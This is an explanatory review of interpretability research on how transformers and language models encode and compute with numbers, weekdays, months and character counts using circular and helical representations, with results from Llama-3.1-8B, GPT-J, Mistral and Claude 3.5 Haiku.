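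"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" describes what the ReLU neurons output but doesn't explain how their weights carry out the multiplication. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well approximated by squares and products of sines and cosines of a single frequency, and substituting those formulas for the real neurons raised the test loss by only 3%. Attention also did some of the multiplication, because two of the four heads multiplied an attention weight that depended on the inputs by a value that also depended on them.

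Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the MLP does in a simpler variant. Their models added numbers modulo 59 and had fixed attention weights of one half, so attention could only average the two embeddings. The average of two points on a circle has an angle halfway between theirs, so the MLP has to double that angle to get the sum. For Saturday and four days, the average has an angle of 231.4° and a length of 0.90. Doubling the angle gives 462.9°, which is the same as 102.9°, or Wednesday.

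A bank of plain ReLU neurons can do this. Give each neuron a reading direction at some angle φ and the output weight cos 2φ, and spread the directions evenly around the circle. With many neurons, their sum approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos 2θ

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. A second set of output weights, sin 2φ, gives the sine. In the trained model, the output angle of almost every neuron was twice its input angle (R² > 0.99), and the angles were roughly evenly spread. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

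Unlike the exact products, this method gives a weaker output when the two points are far apart on the circle, because the MLP's output is proportional to the length of their average. That length is 0.90 for Saturday and four days but only 0.22 for Monday and three days, which are nearly opposite. The trained models also used circles with twice the main frequencies, which compensated for this.

Later work supports the idea that the answer comes from the bank, not from any one neuron. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency and gave a noisy signal about the sum. The noise cancelled because the neurons' angles were evenly spread, which they compare to a majority vote. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the spacing need not be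 perfect. Even with random angles, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of ReLU neurons grows. By contrast, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

Gated networks are harder to interpret neuron by neuron. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small transformers with gated MLPs also learned modular addition, but a measure of how strongly activity concentrates on particular frequencies was only 0.17 for single neurons, compared with 0.48 for the main direction of variation across the whole layer. These measurements don't show whether the networks used exact pairs like those in the weekday example. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did find neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with a form suitable for such pairs. The gates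 of these neurons read one of the numbers to be added, and their second dot products read the other.

### The number helix in language models

A small network trained only on modular addition could be a special case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in three general language models. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was 80.5% accurate, Pythia-6.9B was 77.2% accurate, and Llama-3.1-8B was 98.0% accurate.

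The activation for a number a was close to a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors. One has the coefficient a, and the others have the coefficients cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalized helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. For the number 37, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 7, the circle with period 2 shows that the number is odd, and the linear part gives its approximate size.

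To test whether the models use this shape, they ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with a reconstruction of the correct one, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. At the best layer, the complete activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and the circles without the line by 6.83. The nine principal components, the directions that capture the most variance, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in a with as many terms raised it by 3.09.

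These models have a direction along which activations increase roughly in proportion to the number, so a linear probe for size would work quite well. But the models relied mostly on the circles for addition. A plausible reason is that the circles are more robust to noise, since 36 and 37 are only a hundredth of the range apart on the line but 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Preliminary results also suggested that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added along the line.

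In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation through four steps, a version of what earlier work had named the "Clock" algorithm:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own token positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into logits.

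About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. The inputs to these neurons were well described by a few cosine waves and linear terms in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas kept about 75% of the performance.

The third step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the multiplication. GPT-J's neurons have no gates, so a pair of them can't form an exact product. The MLPs may instead use a bank like the one that Yip and colleagues found. In Llama, which has gates, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect on the answer than in GPT-J. The helix also doesn't fully describe how numbers are represented. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the correct logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the principal components.

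Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested whether periodic patterns in number embeddings are enough to show that a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division by T. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every model they examined, and also in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained several architectures with about 300 million parameters on the same text and used linear probes to predict the remainders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

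A peak only requires the average embedding to differ from one last digit to the next. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit also varied so much that this obscured the differences between the averages. Fu and colleagues prove that the peaks are necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed. They say that Nanda and colleagues, among others, inferred too much from periodic patterns. This criticism is fair when the patterns are the only evidence, but it doesn't apply to the experiments in which removing or replacing the circles changed the model's answers.

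The linear probe's success on the transformer is also compatible with a circular code. The probe picks the remainder with the highest score, and on a circle the scores can have the same form as the weekday logits.

Training on addition does not guarantee a circular code either. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When the numbers fit in one token, the representation varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

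### Single neurons and whole layers

The linear-readout argument still holds for each ordinary neuron in these networks, but the day number, or the angle of a sum, can be read linearly only after the MLP layer adds up the outputs of many neurons. A linear probe on the layer's input can therefore miss a variable that the layer computes from that input.

Labelling neurons one at a time also hides the order of the days, because seven neurons that each detect one day look like seven unrelated features. A researcher has to compare the directions the neurons read to find out that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday.

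## Weekdays and months: which circles the model uses

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as in the idealized example in the previous section, and they do the same with the months. Engels and colleagues reported these circles in 2024 and concluded that models compute with them. Later experiments support part of that conclusion, but Llama-3.1-8B uses different circles for the addition itself.

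### What makes a circle a single feature

A circle lies in a plane, so one could describe it as two ordinary one-dimensional features, one per coordinate. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* proposes a test for when this description is wrong. A feature is "reducible" if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups in either of two ways:

- The two groups are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are an example, because knowing one tells you little about the other.
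- Part of the data lies on a lower-dimensional set, such as a line, and the rest lies elsewhere. Dog breeds with one dimension per breed are an example, because a dog of one breed has the value zero on all the other dimensions.

A full circle is irreducible by this test. If a point's first coordinate is 0, its second must be 1 or −1, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this kind of dependence. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

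Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The first is the smallest statistical dependence between the coordinates over all rotations. The second is the largest share of the data that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high first score and a low second one.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such features. Training penalizes an SAE for using many dictionary vectors at once, which discourages building every point on a circle from two perpendicular vectors. A large SAE instead learns many vectors spread around the circle, each nearly parallel to its neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

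In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this gave 1,000 groups. Three contained circles, for the days of the week (ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores), the months (28th) and the years of the twentieth century (15th). In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 groups and found only the days and months. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They couldn't tell whether irreducible features are rare or their method misses most of them.

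### Replacing the day on the circle

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, which is about chance, so a model can have a clear circle and still be unable to do arithmetic with it.

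For the two larger models, they intervened at the token that names the day or month. They trained a linear probe to find the plane of the circle, moved the activation to the point for another day, and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts. The edited activation contained almost no information about the day except its position on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

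Edits in the plane that the SAE had found worked almost as well as edits using a probe trained on the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, they left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

These are good reasons to think that later layers read the day from this plane. But every edit changed the day before the model had combined it with the number of days to add, so the experiments don't show how the model does the addition. The edits would have had the same effect whether the model rotates the point around the circle or converts the day to a number and adds in some other format.

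Engels and colleagues also examined the answer. In layer 25 of Mistral, at the last token of the prompt, they subtracted everything the input day and the number could explain separately. The remainder formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model might produce this circle with the Clock algorithm or a similar trigonometric method. However, a different calculation could also produce an answer in this form.

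### Where the sum appears

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation itself. They gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6 + 8 =".

They used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace of the activation to carry one variable. If the search succeeds, copying only that part of the activation from one prompt into another changes the answer as if only that variable had changed. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

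At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, this worked for each input separately. The success rates on the three calendar tasks were 93 to 99%, with subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions out of 4,096. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. A subspace for the answer worked there instead, in 85% of tests for months and 98% for weekdays. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in the MLP in layer 18.

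If the model rotated a point around the calendar circle, we would expect to find that circle here. Probes detected it across the layers at the token that names the month or day, but at the last token they didn't reliably detect one for the answer until layers 22 to 25. By itself, this is weak evidence against rotation, because the probes covered only the five directions with the most variance. In Mistral, the answer's circle also didn't show up in the top directions until Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the inputs.

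Copying activations between tasks gives much stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer part of the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to say February, the month corresponding to 14. At layer 18, the edit worked about as often as the unedited model answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of these edits produced the predicted number, counting both kinds of output, and none produced a month.

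The strongest evidence comes from questions with the same answer but different sums. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15, and copying from such prompts into plain addition gave different numbers. A circle with twelve positions has only one point for March, so it can't represent the two sums differently. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, copying into addition gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the error came from the later conversion to a month.

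The model's mistakes fit this account. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when it was larger. For weekdays, accuracy fell from 95% to 65%. On a calendar circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so we wouldn't expect these drops. Questions that pass the end of the cycle also tend to involve larger numbers, which may account for some of the difference.

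### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Even in "base 10", the model places the sum on circles rather than on a straight number line. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to recover cos(2πs/T) and sin(2πs/T) for a sum s and many periods T. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which are similar to those of the number helix. When they applied the same probes to the calendar questions without retraining, the activations at layer 18 formed the same kinds of circles.

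The angles for three sums show how this code differs from a calendar circle:

| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 12 (calendar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 120° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

On the calendar circle, 14 coincides with 2 because both stand for February. On the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, 14 coincides with 4 because these circles depend only on the last digit. The circle with period 20 separates 4 from 14.

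The same arithmetic helps explain the stray answer 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on all these circles. Some other part of the activation has to indicate the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

They then tested whether the model uses these circles by moving the activation to the angles for a different sum. In "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7, so moving the activation to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, these edits usually moved probability to the intended answer. But the edited points had to be ten times as far from the centre as the original ones, and the results varied by prompt. Edits to "seven months after January" worked for most targets, while edits to "three months after January"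 mostly failed. The circles affect the answer, but something else in the activation probably does too.

The weekday results are less clear. If Monday is 1, copying from weekday questions into addition gives numbers 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. But moving points on the circles worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and the weekday edits used only circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10 and 0 are the same point.

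### The 28 neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues also found the neurons responsible for most of this step. They looked in the layer 18 MLP for neurons whose output vectors lay largely within the subspace for the answer to plain addition. With a cutoff they chose by eye, they found 28 such neurons, or 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The same cutoff gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28.

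They then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer 18 MLP to zero. For calendar questions that add at most one full cycle, and for plain sums of numbers up to 100, the accuracies were:

| Task | No change | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

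When only the 28 neurons were active, most addition errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Accuracy stayed above chance without the 28, so the model has at least one other way to get an answer.

Each neuron's output rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its output vector lies in the plane of the circle with that period. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the angle of the correct sum.

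The MLP is gated, and Feucht and colleagues call a neuron *split* if one of its two dot products mostly follows the starting month or hour and the other mostly follows the number to add. In the hours task, for example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other dot product responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is large when both conditions hold, as with six hours after 15:00. The sum then also leaves a remainder of 1. Other neurons have to cover the other combinations whose sum leaves that remainder.

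In a *mixed* neuron, both dot products respond to both inputs. Such a neuron can still help to multiply them. Suppose the dot products are p + q and r + s, where p and r depend on the starting month and q and s on the number of months to add. Their product is

(p + q)(r + s) = pr + ps + qr + qs

The terms ps and qr combine the two inputs, as addition on a circle requires. The terms pr and qs each depend on only one input, so other neurons would have to cancel them if they interfered with the answer.

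By Feucht and colleagues' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons were split in the hours task, but all 28 were mixed in plain addition. This may be related to how often the researchers could swap the two inputs separately, which also differed between the tasks. In plain addition, they succeeded in only 62 to 64% of tests, so the model may already have partly combined the inputs before layer 18.

Two of the neurons have period 2 and respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Setting just these two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. Short periods separate neighbouring sums, as they do on the number helix. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring sums would be only 3.6° apart.

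In Llama-3.1-8B, the calendar circle is easy to see, but the layer that does the addition does not appear to read it. That layer reads a representation that is also curved, but its circles have other periods, so a researcher who looked only for periods of 7 or 12 would miss them.

This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Later layers can use a month's position on the calendar circle to identify which month the question mentions, even if they don't add by rotating that position. It remains unclear whether the number 8 for August comes from the calendar circle or from a separate code at the same token. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. They studied addition in one model, while Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and the earlier Llama 3 8B, which may add differently.

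### Steering along the answer's circle

The calendar circle does seem to matter again near the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also used Llama-3.1-8B and similar calendar questions. They averaged the layer 28 activations at the last token for each correct answer, then fitted one smooth closed curve through the seven weekday averages and another through the twelve month averages.

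They then moved the activation from one answer to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed in calendar order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes words unrelated to the task became more likely than any day. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre, so the activation there hardly favours any day.

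Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities were from those the model produces without edits. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that make the output probabilities change in the natural order. The paths they found lay closer to the fitted curve than straight lines did, with R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

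These results show that the last few layers can read positions all along the answer's circle, and that straight-line edits can fail because they leave the circle. They don't show that the model adds along the circle. Layer 28 comes well after layer 18, where the sum appears. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the geometry would be "fully computed," and they leave variables in the middle of a computation to future work.

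### Whether the arcs between days mean anything

A curve through seven averages also includes the points between them, but fitting the curve doesn't guarantee that the model uses those points. Engels and colleagues found that in layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday. This hints that the model might use the points between days to represent time continuously.

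*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." If a full day corresponded to the arc from one weekday to the next, times within a day should spread over most of that arc. Adjacent weekdays were 44.33° to 59.81° apart, but the clock time moved the activation by at most 6.30° from the average for its day. Early times shifted it toward the previous day and late times toward the next, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy," caused shifts of similar size.

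The model represented the time almost entirely outside the weekday plane, which contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by editing activations on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size outside the circle, along a direction that separates late from early times, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

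Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" test another possible role for the arcs, representing uncertainty between two days. For days two or three apart, the activation stayed near the angle of one day or the other rather than between them, and it moved toward the centre as the stated preference weakened. With an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than with full certainty. The results for adjacent days are less clear because their two clusters overlap.

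Activations for the same weekday vary across ordinary text, mostly because context shifts all seven days together without rotating them. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day had a spread of 0.65 circle radii, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days, so they appeared to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared.

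### Why the steered layer matters

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment much earlier in the network, at layer 2. They fitted the same kind of curve at the token that names the weekday, using neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved the activation around the curve in equal increments, the later activations and output probabilities changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, like a staircase with seven steps.

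They then measured how strongly a tiny change at many layer 2 points, inside and outside the circle, affects the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest near the seven days, and these low regions extended inward and outward from the circle like spokes. Earlier experiments had suggested that activations from normal inputs tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence for seven discrete states.

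The size of the effect depends on the direction and the model. For small movements along the circle, Llama-3.1-8B was 3.71 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, Mistral 7B 6.68 times, and GPT-2 XL only 1.34 times. For all directions combined, the ratios were 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so GPT-2 XL showed hardly any pattern except along the circle. Weekday names in the output explain only part of the effect, since seven peaks remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those words. They acknowledge that low sensitivity is not yet an established test for normal activations.

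Steps and smooth changes can both occur in the same network because many layers can exaggerate a small effect. Suppose u is a position between two days, where 0 is the first day and 1 is the second, and suppose that each layer changes it to

3u² − 2u³

This function moves every point slightly toward the nearer day. A point a quarter of the way between two days moves from 0.25 to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. The path between the days is still gradual after one layer, but close to a step after three. Real layers don't apply this exact function, but in Gupta and colleagues' measurements, the contrast between days and arcs grew with the number of layers after the edit. An edit at layer 28 leaves few layers to produce such steps.

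The difference between neutral sentences and arithmetic questions does not explain the disagreement. On the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues used, Gupta and colleagues found a stepwise response when they edited the weekday token at layer 2 and a smooth one when they edited the last token at layer 28.

This comparison changes more than the layer, though, since the early edit changes the day in the question and the late edit changes the answer. The same edit won't work at every layer, because the information moves from the weekday token to the last token. Edits at the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Edits at the last token never worked before layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the inputs come together at the last token around layer 18. The smooth steering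 therefore shows how the model reads its answer near the output, but little about how earlier layers read the day in the question.

If the weekday code consists of seven spokes, it is closer to the linear picture than a continuous circle would be. Each day has a fixed direction, and the distance from the centre can vary with how clearly the text indicates the day. Seven perfect spokes would be reducible by the strict definition in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, because a line along one spoke contains that day's activations and no others. But the seven directions share a plane, so a readout still needs thresholds to tell neighbouring days apart.

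The spokes may also be specific to concepts with discrete values. There are only seven days, and the model rarely needs to represent anything between two of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, would show the same steps.

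## How attention heads compare two curved codes

An MLP neuron reads the activation at one token position, but an attention score depends on two, the activation x at the current position and the activation y at an earlier one. If we leave out the constant factor, the score is

(Qx) · (Ky) = (a₁ · x)(b₁ · y) + (a₂ · x)(b₂ · y) + …

where a₁, a₂, … are the rows of Q and b₁, b₂, … are the rows of K. Each term multiplies a linear reading of x by a linear reading of y.

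These products let a head compare two quantities in a way a single dot product can't. Suppose x encodes a number i and y encodes a number k. If we added the two activations and took one dot product, the result would be f(i) + g(k), so the same k would give the highest value for every i. With products, the k that gives the highest score can depend on i.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to find which of 16 items matched a "selector" on two hidden attributes. They located the small subspaces in which the keys encoded these attributes, then swapped the contents of those subspaces between the correct item and another. This moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention. They also found subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B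 Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct where queries and keys match on features such as semantic categories.

### Straight codes and circular codes

How the activations encode two numbers determines whether an attention head can detect a particular gap between them. Suppose a model is writing text with a fixed line width of k characters and has written i characters of the current line. We want the head to respond most strongly when five characters are left, so when k = i + 5.

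If each number lies on a straight line through the origin, the activations are i times a fixed vector and k times another fixed vector. The score is then

c × i × k

for some constant c. For any given count, this is highest at the largest or smallest width, depending on the sign of c. It never peaks in between.

Constant terms don't change this. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) shows that position vectors add linear and constant terms to the score, and that giving every activation an extra coordinate equal to 1 absorbs these terms into the product. The most general score for two straight codes is then A + Bi + Ck + Dik, which is still a straight line in k for any fixed i.

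A score such as −(i − k)² would peak at i = k, but *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) proves that no product of a linear query and a linear key equals a squared distance. In one dimension, such a product has the form c × i × k, which is 0 at i = 0, while the score there is −k². The head would need i² and k² as additional coordinates, and an activation that contains both k and k² already encodes k along a curve, a parabola.

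On a circle, a rotation is enough. Let each character correspond to 2°, so that the count i has the activation (cos 2i°, sin 2i°) and the width k has the activation (cos 2k°, sin 2k°). If Q rotates the count by 10° and K leaves the width unchanged, the score is

cos(2i° + 10° − 2k°) = cos(2° × (i + 5 − k))

which is highest when k = i + 5. A rotation by 2ε degrees moves the peak to k = i + ε.

| Line width k | Count i | Characters left | Straight codes (i × k) | Circular codes |
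|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 23 | 77 | 2,300 | −0.81 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 4,500 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

With straight codes, the product is higher for a line of width 100 with 77 characters left than for a line of width 50 with 5 left, so no threshold on the product can identify nearly full lines. Circular codes avoid this problem because the same rotation works for both widths.

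### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports a computation of this kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many texts in the training data, such as source code and old emails, have a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits.

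In the main example, each line is limited to 50 characters, and the last line has 42 so far, ending with "also called". If the sentence is about the element with atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters. If it is about element 13, "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, without their character counts.

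Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

A linear probe recovered the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters. By the usual standards, the count is very easy to read out linearly, but a high probe score doesn't show that the model stores it along a line.

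Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95% of the variance between these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three and has a more complicated twist in the other three.

More dimensions allow a sharper code. On the circle in the table above, the score barely falls if the count is off by a few characters. A curve made of three circles, at 2°, 4° and 6° per character, also has six dimensions, and its similarity falls much faster:

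| Difference between two counts | Similarity on one circle | Average similarity on three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.17 | −0.42 |
| 60 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With three circles, the similarity drops below zero, rises and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku and call it "ringing". They show that it appears when one takes points that should resemble only their near neighbours and fits them into a few dimensions as well as possible. Circles of different speeds describe Haiku's curve quite well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions.

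A linear map must also be able to slide the curve along itself, moving each count to the position of a slightly higher one. This is impossible for most strongly curved shapes, but it works for a combination of circles because one matrix can rotate each circle by its own amount. Gurnee and colleagues report that it also works for Haiku's curve.

Several attention heads build this curve together. Five heads in layer 0 produce a first estimate of the count (R² = 0.93), and 11 heads across the first two layers together produce a better one (0.97). Each layer 0 head writes along a nearly straight line, so someone who examined only one of them would see an ordinary linear feature. But the heads write in different directions and over different ranges of counts, so their sum is curved.

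### Heads that twist one curve onto another

Haiku stores the width of a finished line on a similar curve, at the newline token that ends the line. The head that detects the approaching end of a line has to compare this width with the count at the current token.

Gurnee and colleagues trained one probe for every count and one for every width, which gave them a vector for each value. They then multiplied the count vectors by the head's query matrix and the width vectors by its key matrix. The resulting vector for count i lined up best with the one for a width slightly larger than i, as in the rotation example. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the line is almost full, whatever the line's width. Ringing causes some smaller matches at wrong gaps, but the softmax largely suppresses them.

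One such head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left in the line. When a head attends to a newline, it writes roughly the same vector, scaled by its attention weight. Its output therefore moves back and forth along one direction as the number of characters left falls. One head's output was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, because its attention peaked in between.

Haiku has sets of these heads, usually about three in the same layer, each with a different offset. One head's output changes most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters left, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is another curved code, a curve in two dimensions on which the different numbers of remaining characters are about evenly spaced.

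### Testing the curves with interventions

To check that Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from the activations at an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise.

They also changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Making this edit only in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Equivalent edits to the number of characters remaining, in its two-dimensional subspace, also worked.

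These experiments show that later layers use the subspace. But the experiments replace everything in it, including any direction along which the count increases steadily, so they would probably have worked for a straight code as well. The heads' weights are better evidence that the curvature matters, because they align the two curves at a fixed offset over the whole range of widths.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted the string "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. This string marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, and some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to it. These heads attended to the inserted string, and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the strings that diverted more of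 the heads' attention also tended to lower the newline's probability more.

### A straight boundary at the end

The last step compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word, and its geometry is much simpler. About 90% of the way through the network, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters left and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved.

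If both codes were perfectly straight, with r characters left and a next word of length j, the activation would contain

r × a + j × b

where a and b are orthogonal vectors of length one. The dot product with b − a is then j − r, which is positive exactly when the word doesn't fit. One linear reading makes the decision, and no product is necessary.

Gurnee and colleagues found a plane that separates the averages in this way and applied it to real text. The plane predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen newline case scored higher than a randomly chosen non-newline case 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the simple three-dimensional classifier and some from the model's own guesses about the next word. This is a decoding result, and they expect the model to do something more complicated for words of several tokens.

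The computation therefore uses a curved code in the middle and a nearly linear one at the end. A researcher who looked only at the late layers would find good support for the linear representation hypothesis without learning how the model computes the number of characters left.

### Would one dimension have been enough?

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model would not store the count along one line. First, they argue that with straight codes, a head can only multiply the count by the width, and the product has no natural threshold.

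A straight code could support a head that detects nearly full lines if the activations also contain a constant. The head can then use the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k) to compute i − k. This score rises steadily and reaches zero when the line is full, so zero is a natural threshold. But a straight code can't support several heads that each respond most at a different gap, which is how Haiku measures the distance to the end of the line.

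Their second reason is resolution. To tell 41 characters from 42, the two activations must differ by more than the noise. On a straight line with 150 evenly spaced positions, the whole code would have to be about 150 times as long as that smallest difference, and such large values cause problems in transformers. Normalization makes this worse by moving activations onto a sphere, where a straight line covers an arc of at most 180°, or about 1.2° per count on average. A curve with more dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart without long vectors. At the opposite extreme, giving every count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions for a single quantity.

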